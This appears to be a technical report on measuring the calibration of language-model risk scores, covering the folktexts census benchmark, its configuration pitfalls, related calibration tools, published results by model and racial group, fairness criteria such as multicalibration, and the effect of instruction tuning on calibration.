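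The developers' few-shot demonstration accidentally includes the answer in the prompt. The question is about a 53-year-old musician, and one of the two solved examples is the same musician with the correct answer letter. This happened because the examples and the test person both came from the training data. The benchmark avoids the problem by scoring people from the test set, but an analyst who scores training records with few-shot prompts could easily repeat it.

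Long prompts can also exceed the classifier's token limit, which is documented as 600 by default. By a rough count, four examples bring the income prompt to about 800 tokens, so the analyst should raise `context_size` to keep the prompt from being cut off.

The population filter accepts one exact value, such as a single age, so an analyst who wants people aged 30 to 40 has to filter the data separately. The filter changes who is in the test but not the standard description of the survey in the prompt. If the filtered column isn't one of the features, the prompt won't reflect the restriction unless the analyst adds it, for example with `custom_prompt_prefix`.

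A matching option adds text to the end of the prompt, and it is easy to misuse. In the developers' example, the added sentence "Answer with a single letter." comes after "Answer:", so the model has to continue from the end of that sentence, where a letter may be a less natural next token. Printing one complete prompt before each run would reveal this problem.

### Reasoning models

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, is one of the three standard question modes in folktexts' *Configuring prompts*. Its command-line option is now `--cot-prompting`, and the old `--reasoning-prompting` no longer works. Adding `--enable-thinking` turns on the built-in reasoning mode of models such as Qwen3. The readme stored in March 2026 describes support for reasoning models as experimental and directs users to a separate branch of the code, but this advice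 is out of date.

In this mode, the model must end its reply with a line such as "Probability: 35%", which folktexts converts to 0.35. The mode works with any model that returns text, including hosted models that don't provide token probabilities. It can't be combined with few-shot examples or the separate chat-template option.

If the final line is missing, folktexts looks for the last percentage anywhere in the reply. If a model writes that 60% of musicians earn less than $50,000 and then reaches the length limit, folktexts records 0.60 as the person's score for a high income, although the model's reasoning implied a score nearer 0.40. The analyst should therefore save the replies and count those without the required line.

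Reasoning also takes far more computation. Each reply can have up to 8,000 tokens, so the full income test could generate up to 1.3 billion tokens, and a 1% run up to 13 million.

### Mistakes and how to recognise them

The chat template is off by default, so it is easy to run an instruction-tuned model without the format its developers trained it on. The Llama 3.2 results above come from such a run. Two signs of this problem are a low total probability on the answer letters and a large change in the mean score when the same 1% of records are run with the template. The template may not improve calibration, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher calibration errors with templates on exam questions. A report on an instruction-tuned model should give results with and without the template if they differ much.

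When the template is on, folktexts starts the model's reply with a phrase that leads directly to the answer letter. Setting `chat_prompt=None` removes this phrase. The developers advise against doing this for benchmark runs because the next token may no longer be an answer.

Some hosted models return no token probabilities, and socialfoundations lists them as incompatible with the standard scoring. A trial with ten people will reveal this before a long run. A less obvious problem is that some services return only the most likely tokens. Folktexts requests 20 and gives any missing token a probability of about zero. If only one answer letter is among the 20, the score for that option order is exactly 0 or 1. Many final scores of exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 are therefore a sign of missing letters, and they can make a model look more overconfident than it is.

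A 1% run is large enough to show that an ECE of 0.39 is bad, since the noise floor for 1,665 evenly spread scores is about 0.025. It is too small to confirm that a model is well calibrated, because an ECE as low as the gradient-boosted model's 0.0077 on the full test set is below that floor. If a filter keeps 5% of the 1,665 people, about 83 remain and the floor rises to 0.11. The folktexts bootstrap function draws 200 resamples by default, which is enough for a first estimate of the uncertainty.

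A fixed cutoff of 0.5 can give a model low accuracy when its scores are too high or too low, even if it ranks people very well. For example, if a model gives everyone in the income task a score between 0.55 and 0.95, it predicts a high income for everybody and is right 37% of the time, which is worse than always answering "no". Low accuracy with a good AUC is a sign of this problem. Setting `--fit-threshold 100` chooses a better cutoff using 100 training records, but it doesn't change the scores, so the ECE and AUC stay the same.

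The benchmark uses a cutoff of 0.5 by default, but calling `evaluate_predictions` directly selects the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy on the people being evaluated. For the same scores, the accuracy from a direct call is therefore never lower than the benchmark's.

Old scores can also get into a new run. If the file given to `predict_proba` for saving scores already exists, folktexts tries to load the scores from it. An analyst who changes the prompt but keeps the file name may therefore get the old scores. Exactly the same metrics for two settings are a likely sign of this.

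Passing new settings to the `Benchmark` constructor can have a similar result, because the constructor uses them only to label the run. The settings take effect when the analyst passes them to `Benchmark.make_benchmark`. In a notebook, switching a task to numeric questions changes every later use of that task until the analyst switches it back.

### Other packages

Folktexts combines a set of uncertain outcomes with the code for scoring them. The large evaluation suites mostly use questions with an answer key, so they measure answer confidence. Stanford's HELM included calibration among its main measures when it appeared in 2022, and it reports the ECE for models that provide token probabilities. EleutherAI's evaluation harness covers many benchmarks and usually reports accuracy, but it can also save the probability of each answer option, which an analyst can use to calculate the ECE.

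LM-Polygraph and UQLM estimate a model's uncertainty in its generated answers. LM-Polygraph implements many estimation methods and compares how well they work. UQLM, from the US company CVS Health, gives each answer a confidence score, for example by checking whether repeated answers agree. The analyst still needs to know which answers were correct to test whether the scores are calibrated.

The ECE metric in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece* uses 20 bins by default and requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong. An option, off by default, rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This gives uncertainty measures that aren't probabilities a range of 0 to 1, but it can make calibrated scores miscalibrated. Suppose half of the answers have a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and both groups are perfectly calibrated.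 After rescaling, the scores are 0 and 1, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Metric libraries take a list of scores and outcomes, such as the CSV file from folktexts, and don't run a language model themselves. Netcal calculates binned calibration errors and offers recalibration methods. Ecosyste.ms' *folktexts*, a page in an index of research software, lists netcal as a requirement of folktexts. Relplot is Błasiok and Nakkiran's package for smooth ECE and its diagrams.

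Several smaller libraries meet needs discussed in the previous section. The eval_toolkit library splits the Brier score into its parts and includes the correction by Kumar and colleagues. By default, the reliably library computes equal-count ECE with 15 bins and a confidence interval from 2,000 bootstrap samples. The probly library offers ECE, the Brier score and log loss. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics* checks calibration across many subgroups as well as overall, and includes both cumulative and binned measures.

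| Tool | Part of the job | Calibration measures |
|---|---|---|
| folktexts | Census data, prompts, risk scores and evaluation | ECE with two kinds of bins, Brier score, log loss, reliability diagrams |
| HELM | Benchmark questions, model runs and evaluation | ECE |
| EleutherAI's harness | Benchmark questions, model runs and evaluation | Brier score on some tasks; ECE from saved probabilities |
| LM-Polygraph | Uncertainty scores for generated text, and their evaluation | ECE for answers marked right or wrong |
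| UQLM | Confidence scores for generated answers | Scores that the analyst can compare with marked answers |
| netcal | Evaluation and recalibration of existing scores | ECE and related binned errors, reliability diagrams |
| relplot | Evaluation of existing scores | Smooth ECE and its diagram |
| eval_toolkit | Evaluation of existing scores | Parts of the Brier score, ECE with and without bias correction |
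| reliably | Evaluation of existing scores | ECE with confidence intervals |
| probly | Evaluation of existing scores | ECE, Brier score, log loss |
| Meta's mcgrad | Evaluation overall and by subgroup | Binned and cumulative calibration errors |

ECEs from different packages may not match. In QUMPHY, another evaluation package, the developers found that binning caused differences of about 0.001. The gap can be much larger when a model writes round numbers that fall on bin edges, so a comparison between models should use one package with one set of bins.

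Folktexts was under active development in June 2026. The best place to check the current version of any of these tools is the project's release notes, because software indexes can be far out of date. For example, the Ecosyste.ms page lists 0.1.1 as the latest version of folktexts.

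## Results on census outcomes, overall and by group

When Cruz and colleagues released folktexts in 2024, they also published results for 17 language models on its five census tasks. Sixteen of the models form eight pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The pairs are Meta's Llama 3 8B and 70B, Google's Gemma 2B and 7B, Yi 34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral AI. The seventeenth is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. The "B" in the names stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover current models.

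None of the language models were trained on the tasks or given solved examples in the prompt. For comparison, Cruz and colleagues trained two conventional models on 1.5 million census records: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They tested every model on the incomes of 160,000 other people. The published paper adds GPT-4o for the income task only, because running it on millions of records would have cost too much. The counts below exclude it.

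### Income: good ranking and poor calibration

With multiple-choice scoring, the eight pairs and GPT-4o mini had these results:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | AUC, base | AUC, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 70% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 38% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 68% | 76% |
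| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 65% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% | 77% |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 62% | 72% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.24 | – | 0.85 | – | 74% |

Of the 17 language models, 14 ranked people better than logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.79. The best AUC among them was 0.86. None reached XGBoost's 0.90, and GPT-4o came closest with 0.87.

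The comparison with logistic regression may favor the language models. The census file stores occupation as one of more than 500 numerical codes. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't use these codes well unless the analyst converts them first, whereas a language model reads the job title. Cruz and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values between people and recording the drop in AUC. The Llama 3 models relied much more on occupation than XGBoost did, while XGBoost relied more on age and working hours.

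The language models were much less well calibrated than logistic regression or XGBoost. Their ECEs ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression and less than 0.005 for XGBoost. Among the language models, the base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest ECE but was the worst at ranking. Larger models generally ranked people better but weren't reliably better calibrated. For example, the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B both had an ECE of 0.21.

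The miscalibration also lowered the models' accuracy, because the test used a fixed cutoff of 0.5. In this task 37% of people earn over $50,000, so always answering "no" is right for 63% of them, and seven of the 17 models did worse than that. The base version of Llama 3 8B ranked people better than logistic regression did but was right only 38% of the time. That is about what it would get by always answering "yes", so it must have scored almost everyone above 0.5. Only GPT-4o, with 80%, and the three tuned models from Mistral AI beat logistic regression's accuracy of 74%.

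### Scores near the middle and scores near the ends

The ECEs of the base and instruction-tuned models overlap, but their scores are distributed differently. Base models gave most people similar scores, usually near 0.5, while instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. Cruz and colleagues saw this difference in every pair of base and tuned models, although it was smallest for Yi 34B.

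Llama 3 70B is the clearest case, because tuning left its AUC at 0.86 and hardly changed its accuracy, but moved its confidence bias (mean confidence minus accuracy) from −0.07 to +0.22. The base model's mean confidence was therefore about 63% with 70% accuracy, while the tuned model's was about 91% with 69% accuracy.

XGBoost provides a calibrated baseline for the spread of Mixtral 8x7B's scores. It had almost no calibration error, so the variance of its scores should equal the resolution term of its Brier score. The uncertainty term for this task is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23 and XGBoost's Brier score is 0.13, which leaves a resolution of about 0.10 and, taking the square root, a standard deviation of about 0.32. For Mixtral 8x7B, the standard deviation was 0.06 in the base version and 0.41 in the tuned version. The base model's scores varied much too little, and the tuned model's varied too much,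 especially as it had less information about people's incomes than XGBoost.

One possible defence of the tuned models is that ten features say a lot about someone's income, so strong confidence is partly justified. To test how the scores respond to weaker evidence, Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only two features and then added two more at a time:

| Features in the prompt | AUC, base | ECE, base | Spread, base | AUC, tuned | ECE, tuned | Spread, tuned |
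|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth, race | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| + household relationship, type of employer | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| + marital status, sex | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| + age, education | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| + occupation, working hours | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The spread (standard deviation) of the tuned model's scores had already reached 0.34 with four features, when its AUC was only 0.63. The model had little basis for separating high earners from low earners but often gave extreme scores anyway. The number of features did have some effect, since the spread was much smaller with two features than with ten.

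The base model had the opposite problem. As the features became more informative, it ranked people much better but its scores barely spread out, so its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17. The ECE was low at first because the model gave everyone a score close to the event rate of 0.37.

The tuned model's ECE stayed near 0.2 for the first four rows, but the type of error changed. With two features, its mean score was 0.15, although 37% of people had high incomes. This gap of 0.22 accounts for the entire ECE, so the error was all under-prediction. With four features, the mean score was 0.38, almost equal to the actual rate, and the error came from scores that were too extreme.

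In a similar experiment with ten Llama and Mistral models, Cruz and colleagues added features in order of importance. The AUC rose with each addition. Calibration tended to worsen in the base models and had no clear trend in the tuned ones.

The abstract's claim that base models "consistently overestimate outcome uncertainty" is too strong by the paper's own measure. A model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer is always at least 0.5, so any model that is right less than half the time has a positive confidence bias, meaning its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Three of the eight base models were right less than half the time: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2B. Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 0.38, so its bias was at least +0.12. Its scores could be close to 0.5 and still be too high for most people, which is over-prediction. Ren and colleagues also found poor calibration on their 31 datasets,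 often with scores that were too high or too low throughout.

### The effect of tuning, pair by pair

With multiple-choice scoring, instruction tuning raised the ECE on income in six of the eight pairs and lowered it in Mixtral 8x7B and Yi 34B. One of the six increases, in Mistral 7B, was from 0.20 to 0.21. Cruz and colleagues report that instruction tuning generally worsens calibration with this scoring, but their tables support a weaker claim than their description of the income trend as visible "across the board".

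| Task | Pairs with higher ECE after tuning | Mean ECE, base → tuned | Mean ECE without Gemma, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 of 8 | 0.20 → 0.33 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| Employment | 5 of 8 | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Change of address | 6 of 8 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| Travel time | 8 of 8 | 0.11 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Public health coverage | 4 of 8 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

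The two Gemma pairs account for almost nine-tenths of the total increase on income. After tuning, both Gemma models gave nearly everyone a score close to 1 for having a high income. A model that scores everyone exactly 1, the most extreme over-prediction possible, has an ECE of 1 − 0.37 = 0.63 on this task, and the tuned Gemma models had 0.61 and 0.63. Yet the tuned Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84, so the tiny differences between its scores still ranked people well.

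With the Gemma models excluded, average calibration after tuning barely changed on income, but improved slightly on employment and considerably on public health coverage. Travel time is the only task on which calibration worsened for every pair.

Eight pairs is also a small sample. If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower a model's ECE, it would raise it in six or more of eight pairs about 14% of the time. The pairs aren't independent either, because three come from Mistral AI and two each from Meta and Google. Sampling noise is negligible with 160,000 test cases, but Cruz and colleagues used one basic prompt format, and another wording could reverse a small difference.

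The evidence is stronger for the shift towards extreme scores than for the rise in ECE, because the shift appears in every pair. Such a shift can lower ECE when the base model's scores are much too narrow or off-centre. The comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning is responsible. Finding that out would require experiments on the training.

### A low error from an uninformative model

The base version of Gemma 2B had an ECE of 0.01 on employment, lower than the 0.02 of a logistic regression trained on 2.9 million records. By ECE alone, it would be the best calibrated language model on that task.

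On employment, Gemma 2B's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.86 for logistic regression. Its Brier score was 0.24, and giving everyone the event rate would have scored about 0.25. The model's risk scores must therefore have been close to constant and happened to lie near the true rate. The same model's scores on income were off by 14 percentage points on average, so luck with the event rate explains its good calibration on employment better than any ability to judge uncertainty does.

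### Asking for a number

Numeric prompting, in which the model writes a probability, reduced ECE on income for eight of the nine tuned models, while Yi 34B's rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Among the models that didn't output "yes" for everyone, GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 0.24 to 0.05. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Across all five tasks, ECE fell in 38 of the 45 combinations of tuned model and task.

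Ranking usually got slightly worse. On income, the AUC fell for eight of the nine tuned models, typically by about 0.02, but Gemma 2B's fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The tuned models' average confidence bias also moved close to zero.

With this method, GPT-4o mini had a better AUC than logistic regression (0.83 against 0.79), better accuracy (78% against 74%) and a better Brier score (0.16 against 0.18), despite having no training on the task. Its ECE was slightly worse (0.05 against 0.03). This is the study's most encouraging result for using a language model where there are no outcomes to train on.

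Employment is an exception to the pattern for ranking, since all nine tuned models had a higher AUC with numeric prompting. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B's AUC rose from 0.60 with multiple-choice prompting to 0.87 with numeric prompting, and its ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Multiple-choice prompting alone would have made the model look nearly useless for predicting employment, although it evidently had the relevant knowledge.

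Numeric prompting improved calibration less consistently in base models. On income, five of the eight improved and three got worse, including Mistral 7B, whose ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.36. Cruz and colleagues found that the tuned model had a lower ECE on income than its base model in only four of the eight pairs, although an early version of the paper reported that tuning improves the calibration of written probabilities.

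They also point out that at least one model was remarkably well calibrated on each task. The lowest ECE with numeric prompting was:

| Task | Model | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant at the event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GPT-4o mini | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Employment | Gemma 2B, base | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Change of address | Gemma 2B, tuned | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
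| Travel time | Gemma 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Public health coverage | Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

On three of the five tasks (employment, change of address and travel time), the winning model was little or no better than a constant score. For employment, the tuned Llama 3 70B was a good alternative, with an ECE of 0.05, an AUC of 0.88 and a Brier score of 0.14, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.15. The other two tasks had no comparable alternative.

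### The other four tasks

Language models did better against the conventional models on some outcomes than on others, even when they scored people from the same survey. With multiple-choice scoring, the results were:

| Task | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, XGBoost | Best AUC, language models | Models above logistic regression | ECE, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 14 of 17 | 0.14 to 0.63 |
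| Employment | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 | None | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Change of address | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.58 | None | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Travel time | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 12 of 17 | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| Public health coverage | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 1 of 17 | 0.04 to 0.70 |

Change of address was the hardest outcome to predict. Nine of the 17 models had an accuracy of 73%, about the same as always predicting the more common answer, and none did better. Even XGBoost reached only 76%.

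Travel time is also hard to predict, but the language models beat logistic regression on it. Part of the reason may again be that they could use the names of occupations and means of transport, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, made poor use of the codes for them.

A model's calibration on one task was a poor predictor of its calibration on another. With numeric prompting, GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.05 on income but 0.23 on employment. The tuned Llama 3 70B had 0.25 on income and 0.05 on employment. An analyst who chose between them based on their income results would have picked the worse-calibrated model for employment. Cruz and colleagues conclude that some labelled test data may always be necessary, which weakens one of the main reasons to use a language model.

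### Newer models

A brief search in October 2026 found no published rerun of these tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. The folktexts developers have run some small Qwen3 models from 2025, but mainly to check that different parts of the software agree. It is therefore unknown whether current models have the same faults on census outcomes.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) runs a related test on GPT-4o, another 2024 model. It asks the model to infer race from names in Florida and compares the token probabilities with recorded race. The scores were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.16, close to GPT-4o's 0.18 on income. A standard method that combines surnames with census data on neighbourhoods had an ECE of 0.10. The lowest ECE, 0.03, came from a logistic classifier trained on numerical representations of the names, with labels from a language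 model.

### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated over a whole population and still mean different things for different groups. If 60% of all people scored 0.60 have high incomes, the figure could be 75% among the Black people with that score and 55% among the white people. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring, for every group g and every score r,

P(Y = 1 | score = r, group = g) = r

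Researchers have proposed conditions like this as tests of fairness since the 1960s, when some asked whether admission tests predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students.

Cruz and colleagues checked the income scores for white, Black and Asian respondents, the three largest racial groups in the data. The two worst models with multiple-choice scoring were the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. On average, Mixtral 8x22B scored Black respondents 0.17 lower than Asian respondents with the same true rate of high income, and Yi 34B scored them 0.13 lower. The differences were much smaller in the other models.

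A gap of 0.17 could change a decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.50, and a group of Asian applicants with a true rate of 60% receives a score of 0.60. Black applicants with the same true rate would receive about 0.43, and the lender would reject them. A score that is too low harms the applicant in this case, but it would benefit the person if the score predicted reoffending.

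Cruz and colleagues subtracted each group's event rate from its mean score and compared the results for white and Black respondents. Relative to these event rates, base models scored Black respondents higher and tuned models scored white respondents higher. The only exceptions were the two tuned Gemma models, which scored almost everyone near 1 and therefore overestimated most for the group with the lower event rate.

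The difference can arise even if a model ignores race. Imagine two groups made up of people with either an 80% or a 20% chance of a high income. Half of group A has the higher chance, but only a quarter of group B does. One model gives cautious scores of 0.55 and 0.45, like a base model, and another gives extreme scores of 0.98 and 0.02, like a tuned one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True event rate | 0.50 | 0.35 |
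| Mean of the cautious scores | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Mean of the extreme scores | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The cautious model overestimates group B by 12.5 percentage points, and the extreme model underestimates it by 9. Cruz and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the split between base and tuned models. The results with numeric prompting fit this explanation, because the two kinds of model then have less distinct scores and also no longer form separate blocks when ranked by the size of this bias.

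But it can't fully explain a gap between people with the same true chance. In the example, everyone with an 80% chance gets the same score, regardless of group. The curves for Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B show lower scores for Black respondents at the same observed frequency, so something else must contribute. The paper doesn't identify the cause or give the formula used to calculate the figures of 0.17 and 0.13.

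When Cruz and colleagues shuffled each of the ten features, race had the lowest average importance. They take this as a sign that the models don't explicitly use race. This is only weak reassurance, because occupation and place of birth also carry information about race. The shuffling test also measures only the loss of AUC, and a feature can shift one group's scores without changing the overall ranking much. A more direct test would change only the race line in each prompt and compare the scores for the same person.

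### Multicalibration

Checking calibration only in a few large groups can miss errors where those groups overlap. Suppose a population has equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women, and a model gives everyone a score of 0.50. The predicted event happens to 70% of the young men and older women and to 30% of the older men and young women. The model is calibrated for men, women, young people and older people, because the rate in each of these groups is 50%. But its score is off by 20 percentage points for every combination of age and sex.

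Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group from a large collection, including groups that overlap. The collection could contain every group that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded features, such as "women over 50 who work part-time". Exact calibration in every conceivable group is unachievable in practice, because a group could consist of only the people who had the event. Cruz and colleagues describe multicalibration as a stronger form of calibration and credit it to a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum.

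An analyst can work towards multicalibration by searching for a group and a range of scores where the mean score differs from the observed frequency, shifting those scores by the difference, and repeating. If the affected people make up a fraction w of the population and their scores are off by d on average, each correction lowers the Brier score by

w × d²

In the example, correcting the young men lowers the Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The score can't fall below zero, so the process must end if the analyst ignores very small groups and very small errors. On real data, some of the apparent errors are noise, so the analyst needs a separate set of cases to check that the corrections help. A group with 1% of the 160,000 people in the income test has 1,600 members, which gives a noise floor of about 0.025 with ten bins.

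The name classifier from the Florida study shows why overall calibration may not be enough for research on groups. Its ECE was only 0.03, but when *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* used its probabilities to estimate differences between racial groups, the resulting intervals contained the true difference for only five of twelve gaps in turnout and income and for none of six gaps in party registration. One likely reason is that a name's relationship to race differs between parties. If 60% of voters with certain names are Black, the share may be well above 60% among those who registered as Democrats and below it among Republicans, but a classifier given only names assigns both groups the same score.

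### Why calibration in every group doesn't make a score fair

The main argument for requiring calibration within groups is that it lets a decision-maker read a score the same way for everyone. If a score of 0.60 meant a 75% chance of repaying for Black applicants and 55% for white applicants, a lender using one cutoff would hold Black applicants to a higher standard. The large gaps between groups in Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B are therefore a good reason not to use their scores for lending or hiring, but calibration within groups is much weaker evidence that a score is fair.

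A score can be calibrated in two groups and still produce very different error rates between them. Suppose everyone in groups A and B from the earlier example has a perfectly calibrated score of either 0.80 or 0.20, and a lender approves only the people scored 0.80. High earners in group B are then more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected as those in group A. Among 100 people in group A, 50 have high incomes, and the lender rejects 10 of them, or 20%. Among 100 people in group B, 35 have high incomes, and the lender rejects 15 of them, or 43%.

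The two kinds of error are linked by the event rate. If p is a group's event rate, v is the share of approvals that go to people with the event, and m is the share of people with the event who are rejected, then

share of people without the event who are approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In the example, v is 0.80 in both groups. Because p is 0.50 in group A and 0.35 in group B, the two groups can't have the same rates of both errors. The right-hand side gives 20% for group A and about 8% for group B. Better information reduces the conflict, which disappears only if the event rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

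This conflict became a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been labelled high risk. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant a similar chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica was measuring error rates and the company was measuring calibration. Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 study of reoffending scores, which Cruz and colleagues cite, set out the relationship above. More data can't settle which standard to use, because the choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of error.

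A model can also be calibrated within each group while ignoring differences among the group's members. A lender could score everyone in group A 0.50 and everyone in group B 0.35, which is perfectly calibrated in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.40, the lender would approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B, including the quarter of group B with an 80% chance of a high income. Multicalibration limits this if its collection of groups includes some that separate those people from the rest, but it can't help with features that nobody recorded.

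Calibration measures how closely scores match recorded outcomes, even when those outcomes reflect unfair treatment. If employers pay one group less for the same work, an accurate income score will be lower for that group, and a lender who relies on it will carry that disadvantage into lending decisions. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model's calibration reveals little about the effects of using it, and they don't present their measures as enough to justify using language models in such decisions.

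## Testing what instruction tuning does to calibration

On the census tasks, instruction tuning raised the calibration error of some models and lowered it for others. The effect is more consistent on exam questions, where tuned models are clearly more overconfident than their base models in most published comparisons.

### Separating the training from the prompt

A fair comparison uses the same questions for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. However, the prompt format usually changes too, because people use a tuned model through its chat template and a base model has no template. A simple before-and-after test therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the format.

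Three runs can separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of the chat format. The analyst gives the same plain prompt to the base model and the tuned model, then runs the tuned model again with the prompt inside its chat template. Any difference between the first two runs comes from the tuning, and any further change in the third run comes from the format.

A test of instruction tuning should report accuracy alongside the expected calibration error (ECE), because tuning usually changes both. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, which is 0.20 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.50 if it is right half the time. Such a model therefore has a higher ECE on harder questions, even though its confidence is the same.

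Even three runs don't show which stage of training changes calibration. Developers typically train first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences between replies. Many now add training on maths and programming problems that a computer can mark. To find the stage responsible, researchers need versions of the model saved between stages.

### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

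Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration further. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

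In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues also tested a model trained further on human preferences, which looked very miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different sets of questions. At that temperature, a split of 95% to 5% between two answers becomes about 76% to 24%. Since the same temperature worked on all three sets, tuning must have exaggerated the probabilities by a similar amount on each. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

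OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described the same change. The pre-trained model was well calibrated but became poorly calibrated after training on human feedback. Later papers often cite the report for this finding.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, so that they could compare calibration at different stages of training. They trained it for three passes through either Alpaca, a set of instructions generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Calibration generally got worse with more training, and Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this is because Alpaca's examples are so alike. On MMLU, a single pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later passes reversed the gain. The harm was smaller with LoRA,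 which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones.

They then trained the Alpaca model on preferences and found no significant further harm to its calibration. This is weak evidence that preference training is harmless, because they used LoRA, which they had just found to limit damage, and the model was already poorly calibrated before this training. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people.

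### Six pairs on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the three-run design on six pairs of more recent open models, taking confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
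| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 57% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat template added another 2.7 points of ECE. ECE rose at both steps in all six pairs. The increase from tuning ranged from 2.2 to 32.2 points and was larger for the smaller model in each family. The Brier score also got worse in every pair, so the added overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy.

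The test probably used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because 15 of the 18 accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285. With evenly spread scores and ten bins, the noise floor would then be about 0.06, so most of the base models are hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. The average increase of 13.1 points is far too large to be noise. The 2.7-point change from the template is convincing mainly because it went in the same direction in all six models. A small part of it may come from the wording, since the chat prompt also opened with a slightly different sentence.

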